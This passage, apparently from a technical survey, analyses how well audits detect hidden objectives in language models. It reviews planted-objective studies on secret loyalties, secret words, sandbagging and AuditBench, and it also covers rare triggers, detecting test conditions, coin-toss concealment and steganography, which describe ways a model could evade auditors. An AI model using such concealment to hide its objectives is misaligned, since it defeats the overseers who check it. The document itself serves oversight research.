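For example, suppose a support chatbot can answer immediately, which earns 8 points, or first ask a question, which earns nothing, and then give a better answer worth 10. With γ = 0.9, asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, so the chatbot asks. If Φ is 5 after the question and 0 elsewhere, asking earns 4.5 points and the better answer earns 5, for a total of 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 again. A chatbot with these new rewards gets points for asking, so it seems to value questions for their own sake, but it behaves exactly like the first.

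In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that such ambiguity is harmless if every objective in the group leads to the same outcome in use. An auditor has no practical reason to tell the two chatbots apart. They also show that an agent that sometimes chooses a worse option reveals more about its rewards than one that always chooses the best. If the immediate answer were worth 2 points instead of 8, a perfect chatbot would still always ask first, but an error-prone one would give the immediate answer less often.

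Some groups of objectives are dangerous because they produce the same behavior in tests but different behavior afterwards. Suppose a financial assistant can either recommend a fund or give general advice. Customers who follow the recommendation buy from broker X or broker Y. The table compares a neutral objective with a secret objective of favoring X.

| | Neutral objective | Objective loyal to X |
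|---|---|---|
| Customer buys from X | 1 | 10 |
| Customer buys from Y | 1 | −8 |
| General advice | 2 | 2 |
| Average for recommending the fund when half choose X | 1 | 1 |
| Average for recommending the fund when 90% choose X | 1 | 8.2 |

If customers split evenly between the two brokers during testing, both assistants give general advice, so no number of tests will distinguish them. If 90% of customers later choose X, the loyal assistant will start recommending the fund. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that behaviour in one environment can leave the rewards almost unconstrained in another where actions have different consequences.

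The best remedy is to vary the tests. An auditor who changed the brokers' shares would expose the loyal assistant, and Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments for this reason. *Learning from Failures* (2025) takes a related approach, concentrating on comparisons where the current reward estimate is wrong or uncertain, which leaves fewer reward functions that fit the data.

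Santos-Grueiro (2026) shows in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if two objectives lead a language model to behave the same way in every tested interaction, no behavioural test can tell which one the model has. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that such a pair exists. It doesn't establish whether real models have objectives like this.

Actual text may reveal differences between objectives that these idealised results group together. The theorems about rewards compare the actions chosen by agents that pursue a fixed reward. A language model's token probabilities may differ even when its choices don't, as happened with the lists of numbers that gave away a PIN. Lamerton and Roger trained their models to stay close to the original on ordinary chats, but one still differed by 0.0043 nats per token, which would add up to about 1.9 bits over 300 tokens. Someone who knew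 both models' probabilities could tell them apart after a few replies, but that would show only that the model had received extra training, which might be harmless.

### The same objective with different beliefs

An agent's objective may also fail to determine its replies because its behaviour depends on its beliefs too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments with the objective of good patient outcomes. It has correctly learned how each treatment works for its current patients. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that improves their blood pressure.

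Two different sets of beliefs about cause and effect fit everything the AI has seen. Under one, the first treatment will help 20% of the new patients and the second 80%. Under the other, the first will help 80% and the second 40%. The AI's objective is the same in both cases, but an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues measure what the observer knows by bounding the AI's preference gap, which is the success rate it expects from the second treatment minus the rate it expects from the first. Without any data, the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Past behaviour narrows it to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer still can't tell which treatment the AI would choose. In other cases the range excludes zero, and the observer can rule out a choice. This is easiest when the new circumstances were already common in the old data.

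These bounds assume that the AI wants what the observer thinks it wants. If it instead pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of cases where the patient does well, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects the proxy to the patient's health, the range is again −1 to 1, and the observer can't use past behaviour to predict the next choice. The same is true if the AI knows that its environment has changed but the observer doesn't know how.

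This means an auditor who correctly identifies a model's objective may still be unable to predict its behaviour. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective also can't assume that the visible one is a good proxy for it.

### When the activation condition is rare

The last premise is that the tested prompts represent those that matter. Let q be the fraction of prompts that activate the objective. Suppose that on all other prompts, the model replies exactly as it would with a different objective or none. The chance that n random test prompts all miss the activation condition is (1 − q)ⁿ, and in that case the replies leak nothing. Otherwise, they can leak at most the whole secret, which is log₂ K bits if there are K equally likely objectives. On average, therefore,

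leakage ≤ (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) log₂ K.

This version assumes that all K objectives share one activation condition. If the conditions differ, ordinary replies are also evidence against any objective whose condition the tests met. This evidence adds at most 1.44 × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) bits.

If one prompt in a million activates the objective, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including one. With 1,000 possible objectives, the test outputs leak at most 0.099 of the 9.97 bits needed to identify the objective. Yet in a billion uses, the objective would activate about 1,000 times. The table gives the same calculation for other values of q.

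| Share of prompts that activate the objective | Chance that 10,000 tests include one | Most that the tests can leak | Expected activations in a billion uses | Tests needed for a 95% chance of one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 9.97 bits | 1,000,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 6.3 bits | 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.95 bits | 10,000 | about 300,000 |
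| 1 in a million | 1.0% | 0.099 bits | 1,000 | about 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 0.001 bits | 10 | about 300 million |

As with the chatbot that occasionally stated its PIN, the choice of measure affects how serious the leak looks. For the one-in-a-million objective, the tests could raise an auditor's chance of naming it from 0.1% to about 1.1%. This is 3.5 bits of min-entropy leakage, but the audit still fails about 99 times in 100.

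Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, makes the same assumption and shows that choosing each prompt based on earlier replies doesn't help if the activating prompts are scattered at random. Until a test succeeds, the replies contain no information about which other prompts would activate the objective, so each new prompt has the same probability q of activating it.

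Real activation conditions are probably less random than that. An auditor can guess that an objective involves politics or money and write prompts about those subjects. If this raises the share of activating prompts from one in a million to one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests instead of 3 million. The q in the formula is the rate among the test prompts, so a good guess can make rare objectives easy to catch.

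But the rate of harm in tests can also be lower than in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow and then goes to a customer in a snowy region. Suppose a condition holds for one test prompt in a million but 10% of prompts in use, and the model always causes harm when it holds. After 10,000 tests, an auditor will usually be unable to distinguish this model from a harmless one. An estimate of 5% for the rate of harm in use would be off by 5 percentage points for either model. Srivastava proves that any method's average error must be at least about 2.5 points for at least one of the two. A model that recognised tests could also create such a gap by behaving differently during them.

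### What a run of clean tests establishes

If none of n tests activates the objective, the auditor can still put an upper limit on q. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which (1 − q)ⁿ equals 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

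After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%, which would allow up to 300,000 activations in a billion uses. Lowering that to one activation would take 3 billion clean tests. The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that the auditor would recognise every activation. If the auditor would recognise only one in five, the limit rises to 0.15%, or 1.5 million activations in a billion uses.

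In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small tests to estimate the risk in much larger sets of prompts. They measure how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful reply, rather than recording whether one occurred, because a prompt that is usually refused may still work once in many attempts. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test, fit a line to a transformed version of them, and extend it to estimate the highest probability in the larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemicals and biological agents were within a factor of ten of the true value.

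This is a strong reply to the claim that small tests can't reveal anything about rare failures. It works when risk rises gradually from one prompt to the next, but a narrow activation condition may give no such warning. If prompts that miss the condition are no more likely to produce the harmful behaviour than they would be in an ordinary model, the ten highest values don't indicate what happens when a prompt meets it. The method also requires the tester to specify the behaviour in advance. Jones and colleagues calculated most of their probabilities directly from the model, which an observer who sees only text can't do.

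### What a lower bound would have to assume

A low upper bound on leakage can show that an audit will almost always fail. In the one-in-a-million example, no decoder can identify the objective more than about 1.1% of the time. But a high upper bound doesn't guarantee that an audit will succeed. If one prompt in 1,000 activates the objective, the replies to 10,000 test prompts could leak nearly all 9.97 bits, but they would leak nothing if the activated replies looked the same as ordinary ones.

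Only a lower bound could show that an audit would succeed, and it needs assumptions about objectives that the auditor has never seen. Suppose every objective that matters activates on at least one test prompt in 1,000, and the auditor recognises at least half of the activations. The chance of catching the objective in 10,000 independent tests is then at least

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.5)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

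The auditor must also almost never mistake an ordinary reply for an activation. If that happened once in 10,000 replies, 63% of harmless models would fail the audit.

Researchers can check these rates on models with planted objectives, but the results apply to an unfamiliar model only if its objective is at least as easy to activate and recognise as the planted ones. Finding no leaks in the unfamiliar model can't confirm this, because a model whose objective activates under rarer conditions would produce the same result.

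An auditor could instead choose the minimum activation rate based on how much harm is acceptable. If 1,000 activations in a billion uses would be tolerable, the audit can ignore objectives that activate on fewer than one prompt in a million. About 3 million tests with no detected activations would then be enough for 95% confidence, or 6 million if the auditor recognises only half of the activations, provided the tests match real use. This approach doesn't work for an objective that could cause a disaster the first time it activates. In such cases, Srivastava and Santos-Grueiro both recommend evidence from beyond the model's outputs, such as its internal workings.

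## What audits of models with planted objectives found

Researchers can measure how often an audit catches hidden objectives by training a secret or an objective into a model, not telling the auditors what it is, and counting how often the auditors find it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report success rates from 0% to more than 90%. The rates depend on what the auditors could see, what the researchers told them in advance, and how often the hidden behaviour appears in ordinary replies.

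### What auditors can see

The debate about access predates these experiments. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguished several levels. Black-box access is another name for output-only access. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing a text) and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access falls in between and might include token probabilities. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

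At the time, outside auditors of leading commercial models mostly had black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough, because a model accepts far too many inputs to test and auditors have to guess which ones matter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because it shows how a system behaves in practice. However, black-box access shows this only for the prompts the auditor tries.

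In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in a reward model, a program that scores replies during training, and not to reveal this objective. Teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model using behavioural tests, tools for examining the network, and analysis of the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the experiment. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

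This result is consistent with output-only audits being weak, but it is a single team's failure, and one in 20 such teams would fail even if they succeeded 95% of the time.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated auditor that played the same game using chat, data analysis and tools for examining the network. It found the objective 13% of the time. Running many copies on the same model and combining their findings raised this to 42%. An audit's success rate therefore depends on the auditor's skill as well as on how much the model leaks.

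### Changing how the auditor asks

Cywiński and colleagues compared ways of extracting three kinds of secret. The first was the user's gender, which the model used in its advice but denied knowing. The second was a secret word that the model hinted at but never wrote. The third was an instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, encoded in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model obeyed the instruction but refused to decode it.

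The auditor was a smaller language model that was given the kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the gender or the word and five guesses at the instruction. Another model scored the best of the five for similarity to the original instruction.

When the auditor asked directly, the models usually refused to answer. Two other techniques worked much better, scoring above 90% for the gender and the coded instruction. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message. Both need only text, although commercial services don't always allow them. No technique worked well for the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

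Success also depended on the exact wording. In a preliminary test, Cywiński and colleagues tried ten ways to begin the reply about gender, and success rates ranged from 45% to 88%. Five were within six percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing, so an auditor who tried only one of those might have concluded that the model leaked nothing. The best wording's 88% corresponds to 0.82 bits of min-entropy leakage out of a possible 1.

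The result for the coded instruction depends on the auditor. Cywiński and colleagues chose one that can't decode Base64, because a model that can would have read the instruction in the prompt. The experiment therefore measures how much information a weak auditor can use.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested similar techniques on the 56 models in AuditBench, using an automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They told the investigator that each model had a planted behaviour, but not what it was. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if at least one was correct.

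The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. Adding prefilling, user persona sampling or plain text completion made almost no difference. The investigator often used these tools badly, and it never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues then had a second model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time for each technique. This raised success to 51.6% for prefilling, 53.2% for user persona sampling and 58.0% for text completion.

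Success also varied with whether the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it or through example conversations. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Text completion with varied prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

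Text completion probably worked so well on the first group because it led the models to reproduce text like their training documents. If an objective developed in some other way, there might be no such documents to reproduce.

### What access to the network added

Both studies also tested tools that read activations. The logit lens shows which words rank as most likely partway through the network's computation. Sparse autoencoders break the activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics.

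In the experiments by Cywiński and colleagues, tools that used the network's internals usually improved the auditor's guesses, but less than prefilling did. In AuditBench, none of them matched the best output-only tools. A tool that altered activations to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

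Tools that read a model's internals sometimes revealed planted behaviours that chatting with the model did not. One such behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation when the user discussed specific legislation. On one model, chat identified it in 1 of 16 attempts and a sparse autoencoder identified it in 8 of 16. But two of the tools that generated varied prompts each identified it in 15 of 16.

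These comparisons don't show that internal access is less informative. The auditors must have used the extra information poorly, like the traffic classifier that did worse when given more measurements.

The way researchers plant a secret can also make internal tools look better than they are. In an earlier version of their secret-word experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained the models only on the guessing game, which biased the activations so strongly towards the secret that internal tools worked unrealistically well. They corrected this by mixing ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data.

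Leakage can be compared in bits when the list of possible secrets is known. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 models, each with a secret word drawn from 1,000 common nouns. They made ten attempts to find each word. Someone who knew the list but had no access to the model would find the word 1% of the time with ten guesses and 5% with 50. The leakage in the table is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the measured success rate and this chance rate.

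| Method | Access | Guesses allowed | Words found | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | Text | 10 | 0% | none detected |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | Text | 10 | 17.5% | 4.1 bits |
| Prefilling after three rounds of the game | Text | 10 | 70% | 6.1 bits |
| Another model guessing from the hints | Text | 10 | 95% | 6.6 bits |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | Activations | 10 | 35% | 5.1 bits |
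| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | Activations | 50 | 75% | 3.9 bits |

The logit lens found more words with five guesses per attempt, but its advantage over blind guessing fell from 35-fold to 15-fold. The two rows use different gain functions, so the lower figure doesn't mean the activations revealed less.

The best method needed only the hints, which the models had learned to give so that someone could guess the word. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that the method would work on a model actively concealing an objective.

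### Ten guesses without a list

AuditBench also allows ten guesses, but its success rates can't be converted into bits in the same way, because the investigator had no list of possible behaviours. The table shows the leakage the rates would imply for lists of different lengths, if every behaviour were equally likely and the investigator identified each one equally often.

| Possible behaviours | Success with ten blind guesses | Leakage at 35.5% success | Leakage at 58.0% success |
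|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 71% | none | none |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 bits | 2.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5.2 bits | 5.9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.1 bits | 15.8 bits |

Someone who knew the 14 behaviours could have beaten the investigator without sending a message, by naming any ten of them. The same success rates would be impressive for an auditor who started with a million possibilities. The gap between chat and the best tool, however, is 0.7 bits for any list of possibilities long enough for both to beat blind guessing. The study can therefore support a comparison between tools, but not an estimate of how much information any of them extracted.

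The investigator could estimate the missing baseline by writing ten guesses without contacting the model. Some planted behaviours, such as flattery and agreeing with users' mistakes, are well-known faults of chatbots, so blind guesses would probably include them fairly often.

AuditBench also doesn't test whether investigators can tell if a model has a hidden behaviour at all, because all 56 models had one and the investigator knew it. False alarms can be a serious problem when auditors don't know whether a model is hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed harmless models with models that hid their abilities. Their auditors at first classified only one of five correctly and accused all three harmless models of hiding abilities.

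### How often the behaviour appears

Through chat, the investigator reliably found the AuditBench behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form emotional bonds. It also found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts.

Chat rarely revealed another behaviour, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. User persona sampling, in which the model writes messages as the user, found it with varied prompts in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Both models wrote messages as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This revealed the activation condition, so the investigator could write prompts that met it and test how the model treated users from different companies.

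Success varies so much between behaviours that the overall rate depends heavily on which 14 the researchers chose. If chat found each behaviour either always or never, a different random set of 14 would typically shift the 35.5% average by about 13 percentage points.

Lamerton and Roger studied a behaviour with a much narrower trigger. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already had extreme views and wanted to help that politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, at most 2.5% of those where the user was not extreme, and at most 1% of those where the user supported a different politician.

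A well-chosen conversation therefore reveals a lot. Suppose a model is equally likely to be loyal to politician A or politician B, and the auditor tests it once in a conversation that matches A. If a model loyal to B would respond to A's supporters at most 1% of the time, the auditor can identify the beneficiary about 85% of the time. The min-entropy leakage is 0.76 bits out of a possible 1.

The audits did much worse because they rarely created such conversations. Lamerton and Roger used five techniques, including direct questions, prefilling, and having the model write both sides of a conversation. They used ten prompts per technique and collected three replies to each prompt, for 150 replies per model. They repeated the audit with prompts that reflected different amounts of prior knowledge.

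| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the activation condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing only the activation condition didn't help, probably because the condition refers to the politician. An auditor who doesn't know who the politician is can't write as a user who wants to help them. When the auditor knew the politician but not the condition, questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly was the most successful single technique, and it worked 17% of the time.

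With no detections in 150 replies, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. That limit applies only to prompts like the 50 that Lamerton and Roger wrote.

The zero detection rates show that no single reply was judged to disclose the planted loyalty in full, but they do not rule out leakage. To count as a detection, a reply had to identify the politician, the activation condition and the behaviour, so a reply that pointed to only one of these counted as a failure. The judge also assessed each reply on its own. A decoder trained on models loyal to different politicians might have found a pattern across many replies that the judge would have missed.

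Audits with a known politician look better when the questions are repeated. At a detection rate of 3.3% per reply, 150 independent replies have less than a 1% chance of containing no detection. Recognising the correct reply is harder, because models under this kind of questioning often invent loyalties they don't have. An automated judge was given the true loyalty, which a real auditor wouldn't have, and hand-checking still rejected 35 of the 106 replies it flagged.

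Lamerton and Roger suggest searching through possible politicians and activation conditions, and comparing how often the model responds to each. In one test, they gave the auditor the activation condition and tried five politicians on the 7-billion-parameter model, with 50 replies per politician. The detection rate was 18% for the true beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the other four.

That difference is enough to confirm a suspicion about one politician, but a wide search would produce false leads. If the rate for every wrong candidate were 6%, about three out of 1,000 would reach 18% by chance. Searching 1,000 politicians under ten conditions would also take 200,000 automated audits if each combination needed 20, the example number Lamerton and Roger give.

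### Why the two studies disagree

Output-only tools worked best in AuditBench but were almost useless against the secret loyalty. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

| | Sheshadri and colleagues | Lamerton and Roger |
|---|---|---|
| When the behaviour appears | In many ordinary replies for some models, in particular contexts for others | Only with users who have extreme views and want to help one politician |
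| What the auditor knew | The model had a planted behaviour | From almost nothing to the politician and the activation condition |
| Prompts | Chosen during the investigation, with up to 100 variations at a time | 50 fixed prompts, with three replies to each |
| What counted as success | Any of ten guesses captured the behaviour | One reply revealed the politician, condition and behaviour |
| Success rate | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | 0% without the politician's name, up to 17% per technique with the name alone |

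The main reason is probably how often the behaviour appears. One AuditBench behaviour is also a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An auditor could trigger it by asking about foreign policy in general. To trigger the loyalty to a politician, the auditor has to name the right person and play the right kind of user. The bound for rare activation conditions implies that tests that almost never meet the condition can leak very little about the objective.

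The auditor's knowledge clearly mattered too, since adding the politician's name raised detection from zero on the same models. The fixed prompts are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds varied multi-turn conversations, and it never triggered the loyalty when it wasn't told who the politician was. But Petri ran only 20 conversations for each model and level of knowledge. The study also didn't try AuditBench's most successful method, text completion with 100 varied prompts at a time.

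Petri couldn't always distinguish loyal models from ordinary ones, even when it was given both the politician and the condition. With that information, it elicited loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest loyal model in 40% of conversations, but from the same model without the loyalty training in 70%. Very small models may go along with extreme users, so an auditor needs to run the same test on a model known to be ordinary.

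Training data was more revealing, as it had been in the game by Marks and colleagues. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models with the harmful conversations diluted to between 3% and 12.5% of the data. A language model then rated how concerning 100 random training conversations were. At 12.5%, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were harmful, and at about 3%, one of the three with the highest rating was. One such conversation could be enough to start an investigation, but only an auditor with outside-the-box access would see it.

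### Noticing that a model has changed

An auditor with access to both models' token probabilities would need less harmless chat to notice the extra training if those probabilities differed more. Lamerton and Roger measured an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0019 to 0.0043 nats per token between each of the three main models and its original. They averaged over the original model's probabilities, while an auditor would read text from the trained one, but a divergence this small is nearly the same in both directions.

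The auditor can use a sequential test, as with the yes/no secret, comparing each token's probability under the two models. On average, each token adds D nats of evidence that the trained model wrote the text, where D is the divergence. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, so the auditor needs roughly

N = 4.6 / D

tokens if they can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

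A test with a fixed number of tokens needs more, because the evidence varies from one text to another. For small D, the total evidence after N tokens has a mean of about ND and a variance of about 2ND. If this total follows a bell curve and its sign decides the answer, a 1% error rate requires the mean to be 2.33 standard deviations above zero, so ND = 2 × 2.33², or about 10.8 nats.

| Model | Divergence per token | Tokens needed on average, stopping early | Tokens needed in a fixed test |
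|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.0019 nats | about 2,400 | about 5,700 |
| 7 billion | 0.0043 nats | about 1,100 | about 2,500 |
| 32 billion | 0.0040 nats | about 1,100 | about 2,700 |
| 7 billion, diluted training data | 0.021 to 0.024 nats | about 200 | about 500 |

At 300 tokens per reply, this is between 4 and 19 replies for the three main models, and one or two for those with diluted training data. An auditor who can see only the outputs couldn't do the calculation, because it requires the trained model's token probabilities.

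The models with diluted training data were the easiest to tell from the original, but the audits found their loyalty less often. When the auditor knew only the politician's identity, 21 of 450 replies from the three main models disclosed the loyalty, compared with 2 of 450 from the diluted ones. The diluted models had trained on many more ordinary chats, which probably changed their general writing style. A large divergence on harmless text therefore doesn't mean the objective is easy to find.

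The auditor also can't tell from the calculation whom the model favours, because a model loyal to another politician could differ from the original by just as much. To find out, the auditor would have to compare models loyal to different politicians with each other.

The measured divergences put only a loose limit on how much those models would differ. For small divergences, the square root of the divergence behaves roughly like a distance. Two models that each differ from the original by 0.0043 nats per token can therefore differ from each other by anywhere from zero, if training changed both in the same way, to about 0.017 nats per token, if it changed them in opposite ways. About 270 tokens of harmless chat would be enough on average to tell them apart at 0.017 nats per token, but no amount would be enough if the divergence were zero.

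A clear difference between one model loyal to politician A and one loyal to politician B might come from the particular examples in their training data. An auditor would need several models loyal to each politician to tell which differences depend on the politician.

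## Concealment that adapts to the measurement

Comparing models with different loyalties can expose a hidden objective if nobody planned for the comparison. In adaptive concealment, a person chooses or a model learns a way to hide information, using knowledge of how observers will measure leakage. This can reduce the measured leakage to exactly zero even though another reader can still recover the whole secret.

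### A secret behind a coin toss

Suppose a model holds a secret that is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The model states the secret if a fair coin lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. The table shows the channel for an observer who sees only the reply and for one who also sees the coin.

| What the observer sees | Probability if the secret is "yes" | Probability if the secret is "no" | Chance that the secret is "yes" afterwards |
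|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "No" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads and "yes" | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Heads and "no" | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tails and "yes" | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tails and "no" | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The secret has 1 bit of entropy. An observer who sees only the reply still has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. An observer who also sees the coin has no uncertainty left, because each combination of coin and reply is possible under only one secret, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The chance of guessing the secret stays at 50% for the first observer and rises to 100% for the second, so min-entropy leakage is also 0 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second.

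The leakage stays at zero however strong the decoder and however large the sample, provided each reply uses a new toss. The coin alone also leaks nothing, because the toss doesn't depend on the secret, but anyone who knows the toss can decode the reply.

A biased coin protects less than a fair one. If it lands heads 60% of the time, an observer can be right 60% of the time by believing every reply, and each reply leaks 0.029 bits.

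### Games between a concealer and an observer

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues study a defender who picks one of several channels at random. The choice is visible if the observer learns which channel produced the output, and hidden otherwise. They prove that a visible choice leaks exactly the average of what the channels leak, while a hidden choice leaks at most that much. In the coin example, an observer who knows whether the rule was "state the secret" or "state the opposite" can guess correctly every time. A visible choice between the two rules therefore leaves the observer's chance at 100%, while a hidden choice lowers it to 50%.

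The observer may also have a choice, such as which question to ask. In an example from the paper, the secret is 0 or 1, the defender runs program A or program B, and the observer sends 0 or 1. The percentages are the chances of guessing the secret when the observer knows which program ran.

| | Observer sends 0 | Observer sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | Always outputs 0 (50%) | Outputs the secret (100%) |
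| Program B | Outputs the opposite (100%) | Outputs the secret one time in three, otherwise the opposite (67%) |

Suppose the defender and the observer choose at the same time, and the defender secretly runs A with probability p. If the observer sends 0, an output of 1 means that the secret is 0, and after an output of 0 the best guess is 1. That guess is wrong only if A ran and the secret was 0, so the observer succeeds with probability 1 − p/2. If the observer sends 1, the output matches the secret with probability p + (1 − p)/3. The defender does best by setting p = 4/7, which makes these two probabilities equal. The observer then succeeds 5/7 of the time, or about 71%, whichever input they send.

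The observer can guarantee the same figure by sending 0 with probability 4/7 and using the guessing rules above. If A ran, the chance of success is 4/7 × 1/2 + 3/7 × 1 = 5/7. If B ran, it is 4/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 1/3 = 5/7. The defender's ceiling on leakage therefore equals the observer's floor, and the two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) had already proved that the observer's best strategy sometimes has to be random.

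The result changes if one side has to commit first.

| Who commits first | Observer learns which program ran | Observer doesn't learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 100% | 71% |
| Neither | 80% | 71% |
| Observer | 67% | 50% |

The observer does worst when they commit first and the program stays hidden. A defender who has seen a 0 runs A, which reveals nothing. One who has seen a 1 runs A a quarter of the time, so the output matches the secret with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, just as with the fair coin. Alvim and colleagues report a value of 57% for a defender who must draw a complete plan before seeing the question. But this defender can plan to run A always after a 0 and a quarter of the time after a 1, which also gives 50%.

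An auditor who sends prompts to a language model is in this weak position, since the model reads the prompt before it replies.

Alvim and colleagues also apply the theory to the kind of login check whose running time gave away a PIN. Their example compares the bits of a three-bit password, and the observer starts out giving the two most likely passwords probabilities of 43.8% and 21.9%. For any fixed order of comparison, some input raises the observer's chance of guessing the password to 93%. Choosing the order at random limits that chance to 66%, and so does a slower check that always takes the same time. An observer can reach this limit by trying one of the two most likely passwords and guessing the other if it fails, which is right 65.7% of the time.

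These guarantees assume that both sides know every available action. If the defender in the two-program example also had a program that always outputs 0, the observer's floor would fall from 71% to 50%. An auditor can't list everything that a model or its trainer might do, and so can't calculate an equilibrium.

### Messages that look ordinary

The coin hides what the secret is, but not necessarily that the model is hiding something. Steganography means concealing the existence of a message. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, describes two prisoners who exchange letters that a warden reads. The warden knows how their system works but doesn't have their key. Let P_C be the probabilities of innocent letters and P_S those of letters with a hidden message. The system is perfectly secure if

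D(P_C ‖ P_S) = 0,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two sets of probabilities are then identical, and reading a letter doesn't help the warden decide whether it contains a message.

Cachin shows that if the divergence is at most ε bits and the warden never accuses innocent prisoners, the warden misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), which is about 93% for ε = 0.1. The evidence accumulates over many independent letters unless the divergence is exactly zero.

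The coin is perfectly secure in this sense if an ordinary model would answer "yes" half the time anyway. If an ordinary model would answer "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits per reply. An observer who accepts a small, fixed rate of false alarms can then detect the hiding after enough replies, but still learns nothing about the secret.

Cachin warns that the definition is only as good as its description of ordinary messages. Random bits are perfectly secure if innocent prisoners also send random bits, but no warden would allow that. Anwar and colleagues see a similar problem with the written reasoning of language models. An auditor who wants to know what harmless reasoning looks like would first have to know which examples contain nothing hidden.

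### A trait in lists of numbers

One reader can also use a pattern that other readers of the same text miss, even when nobody intended that difference. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model trained on number lists from a teacher model could pick up the teacher's favourite animal. The trait passed mainly between models that started from the same weights. They also gave such data to language models as text to examine, and those models didn't reliably detect the trait.

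They explain why the shared origin matters with a theorem about small training steps. If the student starts from the weights that the teacher had before acquiring the trait, then imitating the teacher on any data moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a student with different starting weights.

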